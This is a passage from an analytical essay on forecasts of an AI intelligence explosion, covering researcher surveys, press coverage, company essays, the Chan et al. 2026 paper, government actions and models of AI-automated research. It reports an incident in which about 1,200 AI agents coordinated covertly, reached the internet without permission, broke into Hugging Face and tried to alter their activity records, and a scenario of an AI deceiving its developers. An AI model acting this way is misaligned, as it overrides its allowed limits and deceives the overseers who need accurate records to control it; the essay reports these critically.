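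People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent and of an extremely good outcome at 28 per cent, both higher than the most-cited authors' figures. This suggests that people drawn to the subject had stronger hopes as well as stronger fears. The Greek researchers were the most hopeful group, though there were only 26 of them.

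An average could come from two opposed camps, so the individual answers are more informative. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Nearly half of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

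Labels designed for texts don't fit survey respondents well when they see a chance of both good outcomes and extinction. Someone who gives good outcomes a 60 per cent chance and extinction a 10 per cent chance is not issuing a warning or a promise. The view is conditional only if that person can name something the outcome depends on. Authors usually commit to an ending or a condition, so their books are a poor guide to how common such mixed views are.

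The average chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, a year when two widely signed open letters warned about AI. The median had been 5 per cent since 2016. Even so, the share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

### How soft the percentages are

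Small differences in wording changed the answers a good deal. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent. Another random group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same disaster, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen.

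Respondents were even less consistent about dates. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but in every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. A median of 5 per cent is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't measure how great the danger is.

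Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median of 5 per cent as everyone else.

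Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in the same FAQ that she had run a fourth wave in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The published surveys she was defending end in October 2023, before the systems that now automate much of AI companies' programming existed.

### Newer panels

AAAI set up another panel on the future of the field, and its report, AAAI (2025), has a chapter on artificial general intelligence. Brookings notes that in AAAI's survey of 475 researchers, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question covered only one method, so respondents who doubted it could still expect an intelligence explosion by another route.

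The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 42.0 per cent of the public. Experts again expressed both hopes and fears, with 72.7 per cent expecting AI to make people better at solving problems and 68.4 per cent expecting it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

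A question about one country over 20 years gives respondents little reason to think about extinction, and most of the experts expected the most capable machines to arrive after that period. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

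The institute has also had trouble with its wording. In an earlier wave it asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. It then reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that the two are different. Someone who is certain that 23 per cent of panellists will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 per cent chance that all of them will. The 2026 question about AI's effect on the United States doesn't have this problem.

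The experts' dates deserve some suspicion too. At the end of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute designed a wave of survey questions around the idea that AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving AI. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The model solved five of only 15 problems, but it still reached that score about five years earlier than the median expert expected. If experts make the same mistake about AI research, their late dates for general AI are not very reassuring.

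### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Press counts track what the public could read about AI, which surveys of researchers don't measure. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and mark which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it.

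Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Yet the share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. Both can be true because an article can mention a fear and still be hopeful overall, and because such mentions were rare at first. The *Times* also published far more about AI after 2009, so a regular reader would have seen many more warnings and many more promises in 2015 than in 1995.

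The finding about control rests on little data, since the readers marked only 231 mentions of it in thirty years of newspaper coverage. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two readers to agree removed all the false cases but missed about 40 per cent of the real ones. They found a similar rise in comments on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, but their software was trained on the newspaper labels and may have repeated the same mistakes.

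Their count also can't show whether newspaper coverage shifted between fear and hope before 1986. For the previous three decades they had only article summaries, and just 40 of those mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977.

Counting uses of the word "singularity" would not solve the problem, because the word has several meanings. Eden complains that the popular press mixes them up, and that films have made the word a synonym for a robot uprising. A rise in its use could reflect more fear, more hope or more interest in films. Fast and Horvitz sensibly had their readers record good and bad singularities separately.

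### What the public expects

Fear of extinction from AI seems to be common in the United States. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, for Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. The answers about destruction are hard to convert into probabilities, because "somewhat likely" may mean a 10 per cent chance to one person and a 60 per cent chance to another.

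Experts and the public also disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, but the public's median was 2037. The groups differed much less about the near future. By the end of 2026, the public expected AI to manage 3-hour tasks and experts expected 3.4-hour ones. Even these forecasts were cautious, because before the survey closed METR, a group that tests AI systems, had measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Together with the YouGov poll, the gap in longer-term forecasts suggests that many people fear AI without expecting it to improve as fast as experts do.

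### Louder voices

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of warnings by AI experts, shows 24.1 million views for the post. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists the estimates that other insiders then gave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

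Neither the people who say such things in public nor the people who come to listen are a random sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5 per cent on a very similar question. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but also mentions the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

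Still, the best-known warnings are less unusual than the median suggests. In 2023, 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and one in ten gave at least 25 per cent. Hubinger's figure is more alarming mainly because he attached a ten-year limit. The public was already frightened before Coxon's post, as the YouGov poll showed eleven months earlier.

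Researchers' views on the explosion and on extinction barely moved between 2016 and 2023, so "swing" describes that period poorly. It may better describe what has happened since. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent said faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. But its direction matches the earlier rise in support for safety research, when researchers also changed their minds about what to do without expecting a worse outcome.

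## Company and government documents, 2015 to 2026

Researchers' opinions about an intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, but companies and governments took up the idea in those years. It appeared in founding statements and charters, and later in bills. Such documents are better evidence of what an organisation was willing to say in public than of what anybody believed, because people write them to recruit staff, raise money or influence regulators.

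### First a threat, then a company

On 25 February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He described a version of Good's loop in which self-improving software appears to progress slowly for a long time, then speeds up too fast for anyone to control.

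In a second post a few days later, he asked governments to regulate the work. He suggested that past a certain point, developers might have to use computers with no outside connection, and self-improving software might need a person's approval before each new round of improvement. These proposals made his argument conditional on whether such safeguards were in place.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public years later in a lawsuit, is unusually good evidence of his thinking because he did not write it for an audience. The two men and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Their founding statement treated the outcome of human-level AI as dependent on who built it and how. It described the possible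 benefit as hard to fathom, and the damage "if built or used incorrectly" as equally hard to imagine.

OpenAI's Charter of 9 April 2018 promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to general AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, so it could find a reason to keep competing.

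### The letters of 2023, and Hinton

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also said humanity could flourish with AI if developers used the pause to agree on safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk had also incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March.

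On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had made the new systems possible, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He had never been much of an optimist, though many people took his departure as an optimist's conversion. In 2015 Khatchadourian heard him tell Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not then expect such machines before 2070. When he left Google, he said he had thought they were 30 to 50 years away or more, but "Obviously, I no longer think that."

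Hinton's estimate of the date changed most. In a post of 3 October 2026, reported for Chinese readers in Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), he described a similar change among his colleagues. He said the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but many leading researchers have only recently come to think it could happen soon. The AI Impacts surveys found the same pattern.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signers included Altman, Hinton, Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Newspapers called it a warning. By the rule used here it is conditional, though only just, because a reader who believed it would think extinction possible and worth preventing. The statement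 doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction or how likely that is, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed on those points to sign.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for what it called superalignment. It wrote that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems, but could also lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The team planned to build an automated researcher that would work out how to control its successors, much as Good had hoped a machine would. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured and gave the team four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

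### Speed as a duty

Another group, the effective accelerationists, thought the danger was developing AI too slowly. Their movement, also called e/acc, began online in 2022 among pseudonymous writers. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, the movement that had funded much of the early work on AI risk. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified e/acc's best-known founder, who called himself Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

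The founders argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. They wrote that life, markets and intelligent machines are successive examples, so people should help the process along. Even if the physics were right, this conclusion would not follow, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to assist it. The founders said they had no special loyalty to biological forms of intelligence. Their position is a promise in the same way as Moravec's, because they welcomed successors that many readers would fear.

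Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die for lack of it is "a form of murder". He presented AI purely as a promise and named existential risk among the ideas his side was fighting. He also urged people to push technology forward to ensure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true, although Kurzweil had presented the law as a description of what happens anyway.

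Andreessen's claim about murder depends on the same deaths that Bostrom counted in his 2026 paper on timing, but Andreessen in effect treats the chance that superintelligence kills everyone as zero. Anyone who puts that chance at a few per cent can share his sympathy for the sick and still want to delay superintelligence.

### Company essays

By the end of Altman's first decade of writing on the subject, nearly every leading company had somebody who wrote about superintelligence at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI's superalignment team, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of them, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he predicts that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He quotes Good's definition and describes "the power—and the peril" of superintelligence.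 He thinks the promise depends on the United States building it safely and before China does.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of October 2024, is the most detailed promise by the head of an AI company. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would still be limited by the speed of experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics, among other things. He therefore rejected a singularity that transforms the world in days, but expected 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten. His promise too is conditional, because the essay describes what happens if everything goes right and he says that this is not guaranteed. People who know it only from quotations would probably call it an unconditional promise.

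He also explained why Anthropic usually talked about risks. He thought the market would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the dangers were less settled and effort could do more to reduce them. Another reason was that a company praising its own product can sound like a propagandist.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, of 10 June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Researchers were already using AI to work faster on AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought people would adapt, as they had before. He wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The essay is a promise, since most readers would finish it expecting a good outcome, whereas in 2015 Altman had called this technology the greatest threat to humanity.

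Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* followed on 30 July 2025. He reported that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He thought the outcome depended on who would direct the machines. They could serve individuals, as he said Meta intended, or other companies could use them centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving everybody else to live on handouts. Although this prediction is formally conditional, it presents Meta's business plan as the good outcome and its competitors' plans as the bad one.

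In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the risks he had mostly set aside in his 2024 essay. It covers machines that escape control, weapons in the hands of individuals, dictators with AI, lost jobs and the disorder that very fast change might bring. He reported that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and might be only a year or two away from building its next generation by itself. He called stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable" but thought humanity's odds were good if people acted carefully. In September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.

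His colleague Jack Clark sounded less sure. In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May, Clark (2026) saw at least a 60 per cent chance that AI research would be done with no humans involved by the end of 2028. He called this "a reluctant view" and wasn't sure society was ready. He predicted the mechanism but made no claim about the outcome.

### Warnings in 2025

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published on 3 April 2025, is a scenario with two endings that readers can choose between. In the story, a fictional company automates its research, and by the autumn of 2027 its staff have evidence that their best system is deceiving them. A committee has to decide whether to carry on. If it does, the machines kill nearly everyone in 2030 with a biological weapon. If it slows down, the company builds a system that people can trust, but a handful of people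 end up controlling the world.

By contrast, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is a plain warning. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, we should expect no one to survive.

The Future of Life Institute published another statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories acknowledged that AI tools might bring great health and prosperity, but called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Many of the same people had asked in 2023 for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement is conditional and close to a warning.

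### The paper of 28 September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in the autumn, was the first full technical case for the explosion to carry the names of senior scientists at rival AI companies. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. They also include economists, a philosopher and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reports, so their requests do not bind their employers.

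They cite Good, and define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on the software loop because it is the fastest. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and the authors tentatively expect it to handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Their case for what could happen after that has four steps:

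1. OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A day's work by one researcher takes an AI roughly 500,000. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that is enough for 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. Leading companies employ thousands.
2. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort. The authors assume that **dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
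3. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. The ratio of the two, r, is the number to watch. Above 1, each improvement makes the next come sooner, and below 1 progress fades.
4. Past data give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's worth at today's pace takes five weeks.

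Yudkowsky posted the same series in 1996, using assumed values instead of estimates. The doubling times here shrink more slowly than his, but with these estimates the formula still reaches infinity after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule this out, as Solomonoff had said of his own equations.

The result is sensitive to λ − β. If the difference were 0.1 instead of 0.39, a tenfold speed-up would take about five years and require software several billion times as good as today's, and the process might well hit a physical limit first. The paper's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but in two of the three the 90 per cent range extends below 1. The paper also notes that r might be lower than estimated, because the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some gains credited to clever software may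 have needed the extra computers. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training, could push r up.

They name other obstacles, with evidence of uneven quality:

- **Computing power.** If experiments must grow in step with the largest models, software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must.
- **Data.** The internet won't supply enough text to keep up even the present pace beyond 2028. Models can practise on problems with checkable answers, which works well in mathematics and programming and may work badly in biology.
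- **Tasks that resist automation.** A model by Davidson and colleagues suggests that fast enough automation could outrun them, but nobody has measured which tasks they are.
- **Waiting.** A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers.

The paper concludes that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, but that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one. This is a modest claim from such well-known people, and I think it goes about as far as the evidence allows.

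The paper covers the benefits in two sentences. Cures and new technologies, including the nanotechnology that Eric Drexler has promoted since the 1980s, could come years or decades sooner. The paper gives much more space to the risks. One is speed itself, because defences often depend on slower work than attacks do. AI could hasten the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person.

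Another risk is loss of control. People who no longer do the research may lose the skill to spot mistakes in it, and a misaligned system could corrupt its successors. The authors cite an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents organised themselves on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then tried to alter the records of what they had done. The authors say that more capable systems might survive outside their operators' computers, with consequences as severe as human extinction.

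The remaining risk exists even if the machine is perfectly obedient, because it depends on whom the machine obeys. Bostrom's 2014 argument was mostly about the machine's own goals. Courts, rival companies and rival states restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think the rest. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and fear of that might tempt a rival to strike first.

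Chan and colleagues ask governments to have companies report how far they have automated their research and how fast their models are improving, perhaps to auditors working inside the companies. They also ask governments to prepare ways to slow the process and to plan now for the consequences, since laws and institutions take years to build. The ways to slow it include conditions for further development, isolated computers, international agreements that inspectors can verify, and a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, which GovAI's page of the same title calls a "speed limit". Altman's 2015 post had already included isolated computers and conditions on each further step.

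The paper acknowledges that badly designed powers could let a government hold back every company but its favourite. It also acknowledges that AI might speed up safety research, or become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before the rest. Its argument is conditional, but closer to a warning than a promise, because preparation has to come before the explosion: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

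### Governments

Governments had begun to present the two framings together three years earlier. The British government prepared *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* for a summit on AI safety in November 2023. The paper opens with AI's promise to transform nearly every aspect of life. The summit took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration stating that AI offers "enormous global opportunities" and could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

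Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that both the European Union's AI Act and a White House security memorandum name self-improvement as a concern. The 2024 Act raises it in the preamble, which mentions models copying themselves or training other models. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties.

The second Trump administration emphasized the promise of AI over the warning. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states both the promise and the warning in one sentence, which says that advanced AI will "make our Nation stronger" but brings new security concerns.

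Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close"*, mentions that by September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of questionable behaviour by their models, mostly without known harm. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its framing is a warning that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in a November headline that it would criminalise today's AI, which is a fair worry about any ban that relies on precursors. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

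President Trump took another course on 29 September, the day after Chan and colleagues published their paper. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to set up safety teams and hire auditors.

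The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that "Super Intelligence" and "SI" are now the preferred terms in official documents. The order did not change any legal definition, but a federal agency may now describe ordinary software, such as a spam filter, with the word that Bostrom chose for his title and that Sanders and Casar use for something they want to forbid. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces "the Era of Super Intelligence", as if the forecast had already come true. The phrase will appear much more often in official papers after September 2026 because of this change in terminology, not because of Good's loop.

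British officials have kept the narrower definition of recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 defines it as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention, which would exclude Altman's "larval version".

| Date | Document | Good ending | Bad ending | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman's first post | Barely discussed | Extinction | Warning |
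| December 2015 | OpenAI's founding statement | Benefit to everyone | Damage from AI built or used badly | Conditional |
| October 2023 | Andreessen's manifesto | Lives saved, growth without end | Only if people slow down | Promise |
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | A century of medicine in a decade | Mentioned, mostly set aside | Conditional |
| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Abundance | Lost jobs, misaligned systems | Promise |
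| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, *Personal Superintelligence* | Everyone has their own | Rivals automate all work | Conditional, close to promise |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | None | Everyone dies | Warning |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Good odds with care | Five kinds of disaster | Conditional |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | Cures years sooner | Lost control, concentrated power | Conditional, close to warning |

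### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Perrigo (2026) observes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic warn about self-improving AI while they work to build it. Critics have long suspected that the warnings help the companies commercially.

Andreessen made one version of this charge in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He borrowed a story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his account, the believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are company heads who want regulations that small competitors cannot afford. Another version treats the warnings as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful and investors like powerful products. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied to the pause letter in March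 2023 that it exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from harm that companies were already causing. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks, because American law punishes companies that hide serious risks from investors, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. The theory about regulation gained some support in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Later evidence is less favorable to it. *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A small competitor could also meet nearly all the requirements of the accord that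 the companies signed in 2026.

Advertising cannot explain why Altman was alarmed before he had an AI company, or why Hinton left one. Most of the argument is also decades older than the firms. A self-interested warning can still be true, so the test is whether the reasoning holds up, which for the loop depends on the value of r and the obstacles.

A company's warnings about superintelligence can serve its interests even when its fear is real. If superintelligence is coming anyway and could be disastrous, careful people should build it first, and each company considers itself careful. Altman's 2015 email follows this reasoning, and Anthropic has described its own existence as a similar bet. Such warnings help a company recruit worried researchers and give it a reason to hurry. This explanation fits the documents better than either of the cynical theories.

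Companies' sacrifices are more informative than their documents, and the record is mixed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Stan. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and the *New York Times* revealed that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Lermen (2026), who lists forecasts by Pachocki and Clark, sensibly adds that statements from commercial laboratories need to be read in context.

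### A limit on how far machines may outgrow people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits would move as safety research advanced. This condition was more specific than any OpenAI had published before. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Altman, who in 2015 had wanted governments to impose such checks, was now asking competitors to agree on them. This leaves open the problem of a rival who doesn't join, which Vinge and Good both thought fatal.

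Any such agreement needs a measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on average, its perplexity is about 10. Better models have lower perplexity. It is easy to calculate and falls fairly smoothly as models grow, so a laboratory could predict when a model would reach an agreed limit. But no particular perplexity corresponds to human-level ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were already better than people at predicting the next word, years before those models could do a researcher's job.

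Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who had helped discover how predictably this kind of measure improves with scale, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A model's score comes from its first stage of training, on text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. This can make it far better at research without improving its predictions of text. A laboratory close to its limit could do more reinforcement learning without any more training on text, and Kaplan expects a perplexity limit to encourage this.

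## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Altman and Kaplan were discussing how to measure a model's abilities, but whether an intelligence explosion is under way depends on how much a better model speeds up work on the next one. Good could not measure that in 1965 because no machine did such work, and Chalmers had to assume it in his proportionality thesis. By 2026, AI systems did enough of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI for people to start measuring how much they did.

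### Harder ideas, more researchers

In a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduced the question to one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software quality means roughly how much a system can do with a fixed amount of computing power.

Suppose AI supplies all the research effort and nobody adds any hardware:

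1. To double software quality, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it.
3. After each doubling, the AI researchers get twice as much done in a month, because they run on the better software.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

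| r | First four doublings, in months | When progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | After about 3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | After about 8 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Never |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Never, because it slows down |

With r at 1.2, progress speeds up, but software has to become a million times better before the pace is ten times as fast, and software may reach a physical limit first. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold of 1, above which growth is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve. Chan and colleagues also used this threshold in September 2026, with a second adjustable number that makes their doubling times shorten somewhat faster.

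Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues' central figures ran from 1.2 to 1.9, and a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allowed anything from 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes this spread to poor data. To estimate r for language models, researchers measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing. That count leaves out the work behind ideas borrowed from other parts of AI, so it may understate the effort that progress required. One reader of the Forethought paper worried that its formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence. That is a fair worry about any of these models, including the table above.

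The model also treats research effort as a single thing, although AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. If thinking can replace computing power, a large number of AI researchers will find ways to manage with few experiments. If the two are needed together, adding researchers soon stops helping unless computing power grows too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this on data from four AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of the same model. The two inputs looked like substitutes in the basic version, but seemed to be needed together in the version that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest AI models.

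### What the companies count

The simplest measure is code output. Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that the share was above 90 per cent in September, and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

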